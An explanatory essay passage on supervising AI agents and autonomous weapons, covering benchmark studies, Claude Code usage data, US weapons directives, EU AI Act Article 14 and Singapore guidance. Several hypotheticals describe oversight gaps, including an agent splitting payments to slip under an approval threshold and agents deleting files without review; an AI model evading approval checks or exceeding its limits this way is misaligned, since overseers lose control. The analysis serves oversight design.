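Supervision saves effort only if the agent can do most of the work. With GPT-4o, a person who took 15 per cent of the steps almost doubled the agent's success rate. People usually stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong. With the weaker Llama model, people had to take nearly half the steps and still completed fewer tasks than they did without the agent.

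The improvement over the agent alone is large enough to take seriously, but the six-point lead over a person working alone is much less certain. If each of the three researchers did every task, that lead amounts to about five attempts out of 81, and the researchers had helped build the tool. Counting steps also understates the user's effort, as it did with robots, because each proposed step runs after five seconds and she has to watch all of them, including the 85 per cent she leaves to the agent. The tasks tested whether the user and agent together reached the right result, not whether the user could stop a dangerous action in those five seconds.

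*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, but with simulated people. GPT-4.1 played the users in 397 tasks, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining, and five models were tested as the agent. In one condition, the agent worked alone. In another, called equal partnership, it could ask the user for information, feedback or permission, and the system sent riskier actions to the user for approval. Averaged over models and types of task, partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points and a score that gave partial credit by 11.5 points.

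More human involvement didn't reliably improve results. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on research tasks rose from 13 to 67 per cent, with the simulated user taking 20 per cent of the steps. With Llama 3.1 8B on coding tasks, the user took 41 per cent of the steps and success stayed at 1.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent has to be capable enough to use the help.

A supervisor who watches an agent and comments freely can make its work worse. In a further condition, the simulated user volunteered information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. Among the coding and research tasks, 27 that had failed under equal partnership now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. In the failures the researchers examined, the user had spoken too early or had given distracting or redundant information.

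On 35 tasks with a protected action, such as changing a customer's booking, partnership raised the safety rate by an average of 26.9 points. When GPT-4.1 could ask only for permission, it never took a protected action without approval. When it could ask only for information, or only for feedback, it stayed safe in just over half of the tasks. This supports requiring approval for a few sensitive actions, even when the system can ask questions.

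The measure has a serious weakness, however. It counts a task as safe if the agent obtained approval for every protected action, whether or not the approval was wise. Someone who approved everything without reading it would get a perfect score. The benchmark also uses simulated users, who don't get tired after 50 prompts, so it can't measure the fatigue that on-the-loop supervision is supposed to prevent. Wu and colleagues left out the level closest to on-the-loop supervision, in which the agent runs by itself and a person confirms only key steps, because they considered it too similar to full automation to add much.

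Real people took part in a smaller experiment by Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*. Ten young data scientists guided a group of AI agents that wrote programs for producing research documents. The researchers scored each program's output by its similarity to existing documents, and compared different ways of dividing an hour between guided and automatic work:

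| Minutes with a person | Minutes automatic | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 36.8 |
| 60 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 46.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 42.3 |

Of the four approaches, full supervision scored lowest and guidance followed by automatic work scored highest. People supplied facts that the agents couldn't easily discover, such as which databases they could use, and made vague goals precise. In the automatic stage, the agents could then use what they had learned to try about six programs a minute. Half an hour of human time produced most of the benefit, which suggests that people can contribute more by setting the agents up well than by supervising them to the end.

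Each average comes from only three runs, so the order of the two mixed arrangements could easily change. Participants also grew tired, which may have lowered the score for full supervision. The experiment measured document quality and involved no dangerous actions. Having people leave for the last ten minutes could be excellent for writing documents, where someone can throw away a poor draft, but reckless for deleting files.

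### What users do when they can choose

Programmers who use coding agents move towards on-the-loop supervision as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

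Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly interprets the data as supervision changing form rather than disappearing. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that more autonomous agents are harder to supervise casually and give users a reason to supervise them less.

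Interviews with practitioners support both descriptions. Those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they watched according to the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several often skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

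The usage data can't show that experienced users are safer, because it doesn't record how many dangerous actions happened or how many the users stopped. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most could equally have been about code quality.

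Experienced users may interrupt more often because they notice more problems, or because they give the agent harder tasks in which more goes wrong. They may also have to interrupt because they no longer refuse bad steps in advance, in which case some of those steps will already have taken effect. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they don't include anyone who quit early because, for example, an agent deleted their files.

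## Legal duties and responsibility

Programmers can choose how closely to supervise their own coding agents, but air-defence crews and companies that screen job applicants with AI have less freedom because governments have written rules about the human role in such systems. Most of these rules allow on-the-loop supervision, but they are less clear about who is responsible when a system causes harm through an action nobody reviewed.

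### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches the categories to positions in the loop:

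| Category | What the operator does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can end an engagement that the weapon began | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Out of the loop |

Some semi-autonomous weapons get little supervision after launch. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target and followed procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will find only that target. The target can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

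By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon whose stop button takes effect too late would not qualify, but it would still count as autonomous, and officials could still approve it.

The directive does not require a person to approve every engagement. According to the Congressional Research Service, people can exercise the required judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then operates by itself. Suppose a ship's captain expects a missile attack, checks that no airliners are nearby, and switches on a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. She can meet the standard even if the gun destroys six missiles without her approving each shot. The research service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

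Much of the scrutiny the directive requires applies to the weapon rather than to each shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from these approvals if they attack equipment, not people, and defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The captain's gun would be exempt, but a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers under an operator's supervision would need both approvals.

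A weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. This escalation rule has a safe default, unlike the file agent's ten-minute countdown, which ends in a deletion if nobody answers.

The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association also noted. A US government paper from 2018 described the word as flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. Outsiders therefore have little basis for assessing a particular weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computers. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA or police forces.

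### Changes to US policy in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version was due by the end of September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a supervisor on the loop can meet that definition even if the supervisor approves nothing in advance. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. The government, rather than the company that built the system, would then have the power to stop it.

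Military planners are moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. But a statement about current practice doesn't bind anyone later, and the directive already permits more than the official described.

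Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service lists a duty to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and a duty to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need, and a newer provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notification of such waivers. Senator Mark Kelly went further in June 2026 by adding a provision to the annual defence bill that would, if enacted, keep the authority to use lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

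### The dispute over human control of force

Supporters of supervised defensive weapons argue that operators may not have time to approve every shot. Suppose ten missiles will reach a ship in 20 seconds, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only four, so six get through. If the gun fires by default, she can spend those 20 seconds looking for the one track that might be an airliner. On this view, requiring approval sacrifices the crew to protect a human decision that would almost always be "fire". The Defense Science Board similarly called automatic operation of Patriot necessary against heavy missile attacks. The directive reflects the same priorities. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean never engaging targets.

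Those who want human control of each use of force base their argument on the laws of war, which oblige attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who activates a weapon at noon can't weigh the risk to a family that walks into the area at one o'clock. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with these laws, and criticises the directive for leaving its standard ambiguous. Campaigners for a ban also argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to kill violates human dignity even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

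In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took a position between these two. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the targets, area and duration of use, along with human supervision that allows someone to intervene in time. The captain's gun could be allowed under these rules, because it attacks missiles at sea for a short period. The drone that hunts soldiers would be banned even under close supervision, because it targets people.

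The two sides are closest to agreement on defence against incoming missiles. Few civilians are likely to be near the target, and operators have little time to think, so most of the protection has to come from limits that people set beforehand. Even this use carries risks, and Patriot has shot down crewed aircraft. For attacks on people, speed is a weaker argument, since the attacker often chooses the moment and could wait for a person to decide. The dignity objection doesn't depend on speed or accuracy, so better sensors or quicker stop buttons would not answer it.

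In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic raised a more practical objection. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. That objection could disappear as models improve, whereas the campaigners' moral objection would remain. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

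Disagreement about terms makes the argument harder to follow. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's directive counts a supervised gun as autonomous, while a campaigner or a company may use "fully autonomous" only for weapons that nobody supervises.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

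The EU's AI Act excludes military systems. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" civilian ones, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppose a company's system rejects 400 applicants a week by default, and a recruiter supervises it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable her to:

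- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse a decision, or choose not to use the system
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

These are mostly the powers of a person on the loop. The recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but Article 14 does not require her to approve all 400. It does require effective oversight, which is hard to reconcile with a design that lets her reverse a rejection only after someone else has the job. The oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more dangerous system may need human approval for some decisions.

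Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs her manager's permission to pause the system would probably lack the necessary authority.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest part of the list. The maker has to help the recruiter stay aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still act on it. A warning on the screen may satisfy a hasty auditor without changing any decisions. Planted test cases would give better evidence of whether oversight works, because they show how many bad rejections the recruiter reverses. Article 14 does not require such tests or set a minimum catch rate.

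Article 14 puts people in the loop in one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera network that matches faces to a database, identifies somebody, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would reject 60 per cent of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would stop 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the gain is likely to be smaller. EU or national law can lift the requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty.

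None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that tidies a company's shared drive would normally be outside the high-risk rules.

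### Singapore: escalation tied to risk

Article 14 does not specify which actions should wait for a person. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents and go further towards answering this. Financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and apply stronger controls to the riskier uses.

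Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a general framework for agents in January 2026. It suggests points at which a human should approve what an agent does, including high-stakes decisions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and irreversible actions such as payments. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

A bank might use the asking rule from earlier to choose such an amount. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the bank can't recover the money. A reviewer catches half of the wrong payments, and each review costs $2 in staff time. Asking is then worthwhile when 0.001 × amount × 0.5 is more than $2, so the limit is $4,000. If the reviewer caught only a tenth, the limit would rise to $20,000, and the bank would do better to find another safeguard for payments between $4,000 and $20,000. An agent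 could stay below the $4,000 limit by making five payments of $3,900, so the limit has to apply to the total sent to each recipient.

This guidance has less force than Article 14 will have. A financial institution does not commit an offence by departing from the authority's guidelines, but the authority can consider the departure when it assesses the institution's risks.

### Who answers for an action nobody reviewed

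When a supervised system causes harm, the supervisor is usually the easiest person to blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, although the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

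The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she was watching a show, but she had no say in the decisions to remove the second operator or switch off the car's emergency braking.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make officials comfortable adopting a flawed algorithm, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person. Green would require an agency to show beforehand that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims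 to public review. Much of his evidence concerns people in the loop, who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, but his argument applies at least as strongly to supervisors on the loop, who see even less of what the system does.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that removing the supervisor would make accountability worse. If nobody has the job of stopping a system, investigators have nobody to ask why it kept running, and each company involved can blame another. If a named supervisor can halt the system, refuse to restart it and demand repairs, others can check whether that person fulfilled their duty. Article 26 requires authority and support for this purpose. Baum and Laux refuse to call someone an overseer without a real ability to intervene for the same reason.

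The reply is sound only as far as the supervisor's authority reaches. Take the earlier example in which an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions and the trigger flags about 17. If the supervisor stops half of those, about eight harmful actions go ahead with her approval and about three go ahead without her knowledge. She can't fairly be held responsible for the three, because that responsibility belongs to whoever chose the trigger and accepted its miss rate. How responsible she is for the eight depends on whether the alerts showed her the danger and whether her employer gave her time to read them.

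The US directive similarly spreads responsibility by requiring appropriate care from those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it. An organisation that runs software agents could do the same by recording who set each threshold, who approved the staffing level and what the supervisor saw at the time. If an agent then deletes the only copy of a contract without review, investigators can trace the loss to the person who decided that deletions of fewer than fifty files needed no alert.
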